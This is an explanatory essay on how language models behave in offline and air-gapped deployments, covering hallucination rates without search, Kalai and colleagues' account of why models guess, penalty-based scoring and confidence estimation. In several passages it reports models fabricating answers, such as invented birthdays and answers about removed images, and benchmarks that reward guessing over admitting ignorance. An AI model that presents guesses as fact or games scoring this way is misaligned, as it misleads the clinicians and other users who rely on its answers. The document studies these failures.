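# How an AI model should behave when it cannot verify anything

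## What is left to a model that cannot look anything up?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in small pieces, picking each piece by what tends to follow the text before it. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, and this training sets the values of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Everything the model can produce about chemistry, tax law or French grammar comes from those numbers, which stop changing when training ends. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

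Public chat services connect the model to a web search so that it can find information from after its training cutoff. Many organisations cannot or will not allow this. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, give the usual reasons: a cloud provider can see every query, data-protection law makes it risky to hand sensitive work to foreign companies, and Samsung's source code has already leaked through ChatGPT. Hospitals must also protect patient privacy, which is why Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, favour a self-hosted system for the university hospital in Magdeburg.

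The practice is recent. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft had built a system for US intelligence agencies around OpenAI's GPT-4, and a Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an arrangement that the software company Palantir was offering US agencies by June 2026, in which they train NVIDIA's Nemotron models further on their own data and own the resulting weights. Nemotron models are open-weight, meaning anyone with the hardware can download their parameters and run them.

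All of these systems have to answer questions with few ways to check their answers. A model verifies a claim by checking it against something other than its own memory, such as a document, a tool, a measurement or a person who knows. A claim is unverifiable if the model cannot do this in its present setting. The claim may still be true or false, and the model may be very confident of it or not confident at all.

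### Four closed settings

An air-gapped network has no physical connection to other networks, so data crosses only by hand and under human control. Los Alamos National Laboratory runs a model on such a network. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026, OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard. The weights were loaded onto a supercomputer called Venado. By August 2025 Venado was on a classified network, where it serves researchers from three national laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Venado has no link to the wider internet, but o3 still has what it learned in training, because that is stored in its weights.

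Everything else must also be carried in. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud. Under its documentation, customers carry the software in on an external hard drive or thumb drive and confirm that nothing changed on the way by using a checksum, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. They must also download the manuals beforehand.

Updates therefore come in batches. Shakudo's *The Complete Guide to Air-Gapped LLM Deployment* mentions quarterly or half-yearly transfers and says that the model's knowledge is frozen in between. Shakudo sells such installations, so it is probably not exaggerating this drawback. The delays add up. Suppose a model's training data ends in January, the developer releases the model in July, and the site installs it in September and plans its next transfer for the following March. Just before that transfer, the model's knowledge is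 fourteen months old.

An on-premise model runs on the organisation's own servers, with or without an internet connection. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes one at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The hospital runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, inside its own network, and the core system needs no outbound internet connection. Instead of web search, the system uses retrieval, in which software fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to the model with the question.

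The prompt, the full text the model receives before it answers, always includes the current date, the hospital's location and the clinician's name and role. It then lists the patient's allergies, conditions and medications, each with the date it was recorded, so that the model can allow for old entries being out of date. Up to 20 of the patient's documents follow, totalling at most 50,000 characters. For medical literature, the hospital keeps a local copy of selected parts of PubMed, the public index of biomedical papers. It could not do the same with UpToDate, a private reference work many physicians rely on, because such databases do not permit automatic processing. The standard software dropped the tables and images from the hospital's own procedures, and Griot and colleagues, who regarded that collection as incomplete and secondary to clinical work, did not try to fix this.

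In a confidential deployment with search switched off, there is a network connection, but someone has blocked it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has written guidance for staff who want to download a model. They should pin it to one exact version and run it in a sandbox, a sealed compartment of the computer that blocks outbound internet access and limits the model to the data and networks it needs. This is a rule rather than a description of a particular installation, but a model run under it with no documents attached has only its training and the conversation to go on.

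Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a model in nearly that position in *Evaluating large language models for automated REDCap support ticket triage and response*. They gave standard GPT-4o, with no added data, support questions about REDCap, a program for collecting research data. Nobody at the university had a list of what the model had been trained on, so the researchers could only presume that the training data included some of REDCap's public documentation.

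Offline devices are the smallest of the closed settings. *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* compared four models, each under 10 gigabytes, that could run on a laptop in an emergency department without a link to a computing cluster. The task suited small models because the symptoms they had to extract were already in the written reports. Apple's phones and computers also carry a compact model, which Apple (2025) opened to outside developers. Apple's documentation, *Foundation Models*, recommends it for work such as summarising and extracting, and recommends a server model when developers need more reasoning. A developer's guide, *Introduction to Foundation Models*, says the model has about 3 billion parameters, is not meant for real-world knowledge and has a training cutoff in late 2023. By that account, its knowledge was already about a year and a half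 old when developers first got access.

| Setting | What is missing | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | Search, live outside data, any update nobody has carried in; the date, unless a local system supplies it | A large model's trained memory, files already inside the network, the users |
| On-premise server with local documents | The open web, documents nobody indexed, tables and images lost in extraction | Trained memory, the records and papers that retrieval puts in the prompt, the users |
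| Confidential deployment, search off | Search, and often site documents and the date as well | Trained memory, whatever the user pastes in, the user |
| Offline device | Search, live data, much of a large model's breadth of knowledge | Text on the device, a local database if the app provides one, the user |

The security label is a poor guide to how much a model can check. An air-gapped site may have an excellent document store, while an app on a connected phone may have none. How much the model can check depends on the text that reaches its prompt, which is also limited in length. Google's *Generative AI overview* lists a limit of 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, for the models on Google's air-gapped cloud. That is very roughly 24,000 English words.

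A closed model can also still do arithmetic and reason. It can work out a dose from a patient's weight and the dose per kilogram, or use today's date to work out how long ago its cutoff was. A calculator would verify the result, and so would a user following the steps on paper. If the model repeats the calculation, that isn't strictly verification, because the same model has done it both times.

That makes the user more important here than in an ordinary chat service. In *AI in the Dark*, a conference talk on deploying a model on an air-gapped defence network, Gheorghe-Roman (2026) lists "hallucination you can't fix by swapping an API" as one of the difficulties. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model presents as fact, and swapping an API here means switching to another company's online model. Gheorghe-Roman also says that such a system needs human oversight.

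### Uncertain and unverifiable

Uncertainty and verifiability are easy to confuse, and confusing them leads to a good deal of bad behaviour. Uncertainty is about how likely the model is to be right, whereas whether a claim is verifiable depends on what the model can check it against.

A model on a sealed laptop can be sure, correctly, that the chemical symbol for potassium is K, even though it has no means of checking. A model in the Brussels hospital may not know a patient's last potassium reading, but it can find out if the reading is in the prompt. Checking a document does not guarantee a true answer, however. If the newest letter in the record lists a drug that the patient has since stopped taking, the model can quote the letter correctly and still be wrong about the patient.

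Calibration, the usual measure of how well a model handles uncertainty, is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence, ninety are right and ten are wrong. The model cannot tell which ten, or it would have given them lower confidence. Finding them requires a document, a tool or a person. Better calibration is therefore useful, but it cannot verify a claim.

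A model can mark a claim with a hedge or a flag. A hedge is wording that states the claim with less than full confidence, such as "probably" or "I believe". A flag is an explicit note that the claim was not checked, with a way to check it where possible. The model should hedge a claim it doubts. When it is sure of a claim that somebody is about to act on, it may need to add a flag without hedging.

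The category "unverifiable" becomes useful once it is divided by what is missing in each case. Without that division, it arguably covers nearly everything a model writes on a closed network, and flagging every such sentence would make the output unreadable.

### Five kinds of unverifiable claim

**Facts recalled from training** are the largest group. A model recalls both the boiling point of ethanol and the outcome of an obscure drug trial without a source or date. Its ethanol figure is as reliable as a textbook's, but it may well hallucinate the trial result. How often models get such facts wrong has to be measured.

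A model has no knowledge to recall about **events after its knowledge cutoff**, though it can still write fluently about them. If the prompt doesn't include a date, the model also can't work out how much time has passed since the cutoff.

**Facts about the site that are not in the prompt** include door codes, duty rosters and house rules. Most were never public, so a model with a later cutoff would do no better. An agency that trains a model on its own files, as Palantir's customers can, gets some of these facts into the weights. The model then recalls them like any other fact from training, and it cannot tell from memory whether they have since changed.

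**Things the user asserts** are a difficult case, because a person who knows is one of the means of verification. A nurse who reads out the label on a vial has looked at it, but the same nurse might pass on what a colleague said about a new regulation without having looked at the regulation. Both statements reach the model as typed text, so it has to judge from the content which kind it has received.

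A model may make statements about its own work, such as "I went through the patient's record". In the Brussels system, the software picks the documents and stops when it reaches its character limit, so a model that wrote this about a patient with a long history would overstate what it had read. A log in the prompt of what the software fetched would make the statement verifiable. Without one, the model can vouch only for the text in its prompt.

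### The pharmacist's three questions

Suppose a hospital pharmacist is using a model on a closed network, without search. The prompt contains today's date but no hospital documents, and the model's knowledge cutoff was ten months ago. In one message, the pharmacist asks three questions about heparin, a drug that keeps blood from clotting: which drug reverses it, how many vials of that drug the hospital's own rule requires in stock, and whether the national guideline on reversing heparin changed last month.

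Protamine sulfate reverses heparin. This has been textbook pharmacology for decades, so the model should say it without a warning, even though it cannot verify it. If a cautious hospital wants the same warning on every drug fact, a pharmacist will stop reading the warnings, including the one on a fact that is wrong.

The model cannot work out the number of vials because it has never had access to the hospital's rule. It has probably learned stock rules from other hospitals, and a figure based on those would look reasonable even if it were wrong for this one. The model should abstain, which means declining to answer a question or part of one. It should say that the rule is not in the text it has, and ask the pharmacist to paste it in or look it up in the hospital's procedures. Once the rule is in the prompt, the model can answer by reading it.

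The model can answer only part of the guideline question. It can state what the guideline recommended as of the model's cutoff, give that date, and name the body that publishes the guideline. It cannot tell whether the guideline changed last month. "I am not aware of any change" would be true but misleading, because the model would write the same sentence whether or not the guideline had changed. If a patient is bleeding and the treatment depends on the answer, the model should defer, which means passing the case or decision to a human, here a senior clinician who can find out what the guideline now says.

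Coverage is the share of cases the model answers itself instead of abstaining or deferring. Here it is one in three, if the partial answer on the guideline counts as an abstention. A model that made up a vial count and claimed the guideline was unchanged would have a coverage of three in three, so high coverage alone doesn't show that a model behaves well.

The pharmacist might then add that, according to a colleague, the new guideline lowers the maximum dose of protamine. The model can calculate what a lower maximum would mean for this patient, as long as it keeps attributing the new figure to the colleague. If the pharmacist asks whether the model has checked the figure, the answer is no, because it had no way to confirm it.

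## How often is a model wrong without search, and why does it guess?

The clearest way to measure how much search helps is to give a model the same prompts with and without a browsing tool. OpenAI did this with its GPT-5 models and some older ones for the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document it released with GPT-5.

The prompts came from two public collections. LongFact contains requests for detailed answers about broad concepts or particular objects, such as a person or a place. FActScore contains requests for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer, and another copy of o3 with browsing then checked them in batches of ten and marked each true, false or unsure. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong, first with browsing and then without. The figures are from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*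 and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

| Model | Broad concepts | Particular objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.7% → 1.1% | 0.8% → 1.4% | 1.0% → 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 2.1% → 7.8% |
| o3 | 4.5% → 5.9% | 5.1% → 7.9% | 5.7% → 24.2% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% → 2.3% | 4.1% → 9.6% | 5.1% → 37.7% |

Switching off search made little difference to explanations of broad concepts, and o4-mini did slightly better without it. Accuracy fell much more for biographies, presumably because they are full of dates, places and job titles. Without browsing, o3, the model that Los Alamos runs on its classified supercomputer, got about a quarter of its biographical claims wrong. Nuclear scientists presumably ask for few biographies, so that figure is not an estimate of o3's error rate at the laboratory.

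The low rates in the top row aren't very reassuring either. In real ChatGPT conversations with browsing on, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's were wrong, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. Real users ask messier questions than benchmark designers do. The grading is also imperfect. When people rechecked claims from those conversations, they agreed with OpenAI's automatic grader 75% of the time, although OpenAI found that the grader was more often right than they were when they disagreed.

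The figures for GPT-5.2, which followed in December 2025, come mostly from the press. Mashable, quoted in the blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), reported an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for the Thinking version, and Samaa TV reported that web access lowered it to 5.8%. Aigazine describes the 5.8% as the share of answers with at least one major error, so the 10.9% is probably the same measure. If so, answers with major errors were roughly twice as common without search.

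OpenAI has since changed what it measures. The hallucination sections of the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the GPT-5.6 card and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) all use conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and none gives a rate with browsing off. They show that newer models do better on these hard cases, but not how much more often a model at a closed site would be wrong without search. The size of the improvement also depends on whether one counts claims or answers. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per answer.

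### Tests of recall alone

Other tests leave out search and use short questions with one right answer. SimpleQA has 4,326 of them, many obscure, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. In OpenAI's 2025 results without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, and o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong. The much smaller gpt-5-thinking-nano got only 11% right, but it also got fewer wrong (31%) because it declined to answer the rest.

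More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test covering business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. Its net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so a model that declines every question scores 0. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

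Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Since its net score is 46, it got 22% of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which it defines as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, which, together with its net score, implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and a little under 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly but gives almost five times as many wrong answers, so Gemini 4 Carbon may well be the better choice for a site that can't check answers, despite its lower accuracy.

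Tests define hallucination rate differently, which matters when comparing their results. OpenAI's rate on SimpleQA is the share of all questions a model answers wrongly, which was 75% for o4-mini. By Artificial Analysis's definition, the same results give about 99%, because o4-mini hardly ever declined a question it couldn't answer.

Scores on this test have risen quickly. When it launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above 0, with about as many wrong answers as right ones. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33. The rise to 54 came on a harder test, since version 1.1, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Leaked questions probably don't explain the rise either, because scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across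 86 models.

Google's FACTS suite gave similar results in late 2025. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-written summary of the paper, reports that the best models got facts wrong about a third of the time. The suite includes tests with search, so that figure doesn't measure recall alone.

### Open weights and old weights

Many closed sites can't run Gemini or Claude on their own servers, so they use open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In its model card, OpenAI reports that the model's accuracy approached o4-mini's on the main capability tests. Those tests mostly measure reasoning, so they offer little reassurance to a site that needs facts, and o4-mini itself got three in four SimpleQA questions wrong. Size also seems to matter for recall. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that larger models tend to do better on factuality,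 so a hospital that picks a small model because it fits on one server is probably giving up knowledge as well as reasoning ability. OpenAI gives gpt-oss-120b's knowledge cutoff as June 2024, so if the hospital still runs that model in December 2026, its knowledge will be two and a half years old.

Newer open-weight models are closer to the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six months, which matters to an agency that won't install a Chinese model.

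Slow updates add to this lag. Suppose a site brings in the best open-weight model at its half-yearly transfer. The model is three months behind closed models when it arrives and, if they keep improving at the same pace, nine months behind just before the next transfer. For a site that accepts only American models, the lag grows from six months to twelve. Raschka's calculation uses general benchmark scores, so the lag in recall could be longer or shorter. But the best score on AA-Omniscience rose from barely above 0 to 54 in about a year, so a twelve-month lag could be a serious disadvantage.

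### Facts that appear once

A model without search will lack some facts, but that doesn't explain why it makes them up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version published in Nature, traces such answers to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. The paper shows that pretraining pushes a model towards making false statements even if all the text it learns from is true.

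Their proof compares writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half of them errors picked at random, and try to sort the true from the false. Any language model can be used as a sorter, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The theorem then gives a minimum for how often the model writes something false:

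error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, compares the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off with the total that the training data gives to them. It is usually small after pretraining, since otherwise the model could make better predictions just by scaling its probabilities for those statements up or down.

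The 2 comes from how the pile is made. Errors make up half of it, so each one has a weight of 1/(2E). If the model mistakes an error for a true statement, it has given that error a probability above 1/E, which means it will write the error at least twice as often as the error turns up in the pile. (True statements that the model wrongly rejects need a separate step in the proof, which is where the two corrections come from.)

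A good model rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns that let it tell correct spellings from wrong ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the wrong ones, and by the theorem it will sometimes write a wrong one.

How often a model is wrong without search depends on how many facts appear only once in its training data. Suppose the data states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of those statements concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. So about a fifth of further birthday questions from the same source would concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. Such questions are usually followed by a date in the training data, so the model gives a date too,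 and that date is nearly always wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts of this kind, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. One correction to the bound is 2/364 for birthdays, about half a percentage point, and another shrinks as the training data grows. Follow-up experiments have largely supported the relationship.

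This fits the pattern in OpenAI's browsing tests. Many texts explain a broad concept, while an obituary or the minutes of a town meeting may be the only source for a detail of someone's life. This difference also suggests which questions are riskiest on a closed network. Models rarely get the antidote to heparin wrong, for the same reason they rarely get a country's capital wrong, but the result of a small trial may appear in only one text.

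Missing data doesn't explain invented references to books and articles so well. Authors publicise their work, so most references appear many times, yet models have often invented them. Without internet access, GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong, half as many as the older GPT-4o, according to the AI researcher Akari Asai, quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is instead the kind of model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They explain mistakes in counting letters in a similar way, since the model reads text in chunks rather than letters.

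### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this goal. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess has at least some chance of earning the point, so a model gets the best expected score by always answering, however unsure it is. Students guess for the same reason on exams that don't penalize wrong answers.

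"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Under WildBench's instructions, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4 out of ten because it doesn't help the user, whereas a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose their data and methods, so a change that makes a model more honest about its ignorance can make the model look worse.

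An experiment with four models shows how this happens. The researchers had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer counted; otherwise, the model abstained. This lowered accuracy from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for xAI's Grok 4. A team that looked only at accuracy would reject the method. But with a point subtracted for each wrong answer, Gemini's score per question rose from 0.43 to 0.52 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.21.

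Instructions can create the same pressure after a model is deployed. For OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), testers asked GPT-5.2 Thinking questions about images they had removed. It made up an answer 54% of the time when the prompt was relaxed about format, and 89% when the prompt was strict, such as requiring only an integer as output. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1, did so about 34% of the time either way. A hospital that uses a model to fill in forms should therefore allow "unknown" in every field.

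### What a wrong answer should cost

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for wrong answers and to tell the model the price. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above 0 only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t, the penalty should be L = t/(1 − t). A wrong answer then loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75, and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0 it loses nothing, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

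The threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong guess at an acronym does little harm, whereas Kalai and colleagues give the capacity limit of a lift as a case where errors matter a lot. If a hospital decides that a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 0.9. A developer can also use the same rule as a reward in training.

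The choice of penalty changes how two of OpenAI's small models rank. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's post about the 2025 paper, reports that GPT-5-mini (which OpenAI calls gpt-5-thinking-mini) got 22% of SimpleQA right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. When the researchers reran the test for the Nature paper, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and abstained on 2.6%. The table uses the rerun and gives points per 100 questions.

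| Penalty for a wrong answer | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (t = 0) | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 1 point (t = 0.5) | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| 9 points (t = 0.9) | −171.2 | −670.6 | 0 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy, but much lower with any serious penalty for wrong answers. The 2025 figures give the same order. With such a penalty, both models do worse than a program that prints "I don't know" every time, which scores 0. To score above 0, a model must be right on more than a share t of the questions it chooses to answer. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of those and o4-mini on 21%, so both fall short even at t = 0.5.

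In that test, however, the researchers had not told the models about any penalty for wrong answers. They also ran a version in which the prompt said that wrong answers carried no penalty and asked for a best guess. GPT-5-mini then abstained on only 1.5% of questions. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's score under the same instruction, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Of its roughly 62 extra guesses per 100 questions, about 6 were right and 56 wrong, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

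Newer models can score above zero at the strict threshold. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon gets 59% right and just under 5% wrong, which gives about +18 points per 100 questions when a wrong answer loses 9 points. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and 22% wrong, which gives −130. These scores don't belong in the table above because AA-Omniscience uses different questions from SimpleQA, but they show that a model can answer many questions correctly and still abstain when it should.

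### Objections

Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and better search won't fully solve the problem of guessing, because some questions, such as one about an unlisted birthday, will always be unanswerable, and accuracy scores will keep rewarding guesses on them. Their argument is even stronger on a closed network, where a model has to treat many ordinary questions as unanswerable.

Removing false statements from the training data and adding many examples of "I don't know" would not remove the lower bound, because the theorem already assumes data without errors and allows for abstentions in it.

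Hallucination is not inevitable, though. The bound applies to models whose probabilities match their training data in the way that pretraining encourages. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, and its probabilities don't match its training data at all. Later training can make a model answer "I don't know" more often, and Kalai and colleagues think it should.

Some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, already measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues don't accept calibration as a measure of hallucination. A model that was always wrong and always gave its confidence as 0% would be perfectly calibrated, but it would still mislead users who ignore low-confidence warnings.

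The claim that leaderboards keep models guessing is harder to establish than the theorem. The experiment with paired answers shows that accuracy scores would discourage one useful method, but not how much such scores influence what companies do. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declined more than half of the SimpleQA questions, when almost every popular benchmark gave no credit for declining. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience. Companies can evidently train models to guess less without waiting for leaderboards to change. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and blaming shared benchmarks is fairly comfortable for a developer.

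Kalai and colleagues propose tests that state a confidence threshold, but they concede that users rarely state one when they ask a question, which makes such tests less realistic. They suggest that tests could instead leave the penalty unstated and check whether a model works out from the context how bad a mistake would be, but they admit that such harms are hard to score. This is less of a problem for a closed site such as a hospital pharmacy, which knows roughly what its model will be asked and how harmful a mistake would be. It can write the threshold into the instructions that accompany every question, provided it also tests whether the model follows them.

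## Can a model tell which of its own claims are unreliable?

A rule such as "answer only if you are at least 90% likely to be right" requires an estimate of that likelihood. On a closed network, the estimate has to come from the model itself. Software can read the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, ask it how confident it is, check whether it gives the same answer again, or examine its internal activations. A site that runs an open-weight model can use all four methods, but customers of an online model usually can't access its activations.

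### How to score a model's confidence

Suppose a model answers five questions. It gets three right, with stated confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong, with 70% and 50%.

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers group the model's answers by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. Five answers, for example, are only enough for one group. If their average confidence is 70% and their accuracy is 60%, the calibration error is 0.10.

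The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Here it is

(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.5²) / 5 = 0.19

Lower is better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example contains six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ranking the answers at random would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

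A model can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC. If it had said 60% for all five answers, its calibration error would be zero but its AUROC would be only 0.5, because identical confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports both measures for this reason.

Models can also overestimate what they can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chance for each. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only about 10% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), while an estimate of 10% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09.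 However, its AUROC was 0.714, so it tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it could settle.

A closed site can repair poor calibration more easily than poor ranking. If a few hundred questions with known answers show that the model is right only 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence, the site can adjust its confidence threshold. Further training can also improve calibration. But no threshold will help if the model gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

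### Word probabilities and stated confidence

A model calculates a probability for every token it might write next. The average of these probabilities (usually of their logarithms) over the tokens it did write is the signal of reliability that takes the least extra computation. It takes almost none, even on a laptop, because the model has already calculated the probabilities.

These probabilities mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability although they are the same answer. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) reports false alarms when a model is unsure only about phrasing, particularly at the start of an answer. Token probabilities can also miss errors that a model has learned strongly. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested average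 token probabilities on three open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.77 to 0.81 on trivia, but only 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions.

Multiple choice largely avoids the wording problem, because each option is a single letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that the probabilities Anthropic's largest models gave to the letters closely matched how often those letters were right. For open questions, they had a model write an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. This method, called P(True), adds only one short step and worked better when the model also saw several other answers it had written to the same question.

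They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. A model trained this way on trivia could partly distinguish the arithmetic and coding problems it could solve from those it couldn't, but its estimates on those problems were poorly calibrated. The estimates rose, as they should, when the prompt contained a relevant source.

Most of those experiments used models that had only been pretrained. Sites mostly install chat models, which are further trained to follow instructions, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that these are significantly worse calibrated, whatever the format of the conversation. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this with a simple rescaling of the probabilities. They also found that models rate their own answers as especially plausible, so it may help to paste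 an answer into a new conversation, as if someone else had written it, and ask how likely it is to be right.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. This costs a few extra tokens, but how much the number means depends heavily on the model. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables, with these results for three of them:

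| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 76.2% | 0.522 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5% | 69.0% | 0.523 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 65.5% | 0.812 |

Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama were all overconfident by more than 20 percentage points. A site could still use Gemini's confidence scores to decide which answers to check first, but GPT-4o's and Llama's were almost useless for that.

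*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random with suitably low confidence. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. A site therefore has to test the calibration of the model it plans to install, because a high accuracy score doesn't show that the model's stated confidence is reliable.

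The test questions also need to be as hard as the real ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a task that became harder as the permitted margin of error shrank. With a margin of 20 years, models were underconfident, stating 80.5% confidence when they were right 92% of the time. As the margin narrowed, their confidence fell less than their accuracy, and they moved towards overconfidence. A threshold that a hospital sets using easy questions will probably let through too many wrong answers to hard ones.

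### Asking the same question ten times

When DeepSeek-V3 invented a birthday for Adam Kalai, it gave a different date each time. Such instability is a useful warning that a claim may be unreliable. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) introduces a way to measure it.

Their software has the model answer a question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, semantic entropy is

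−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose the pharmacist asks in which year a small heparin trial ended, and six answers say 2011, three say 2012 and one says 2014. The semantic entropy is

0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90

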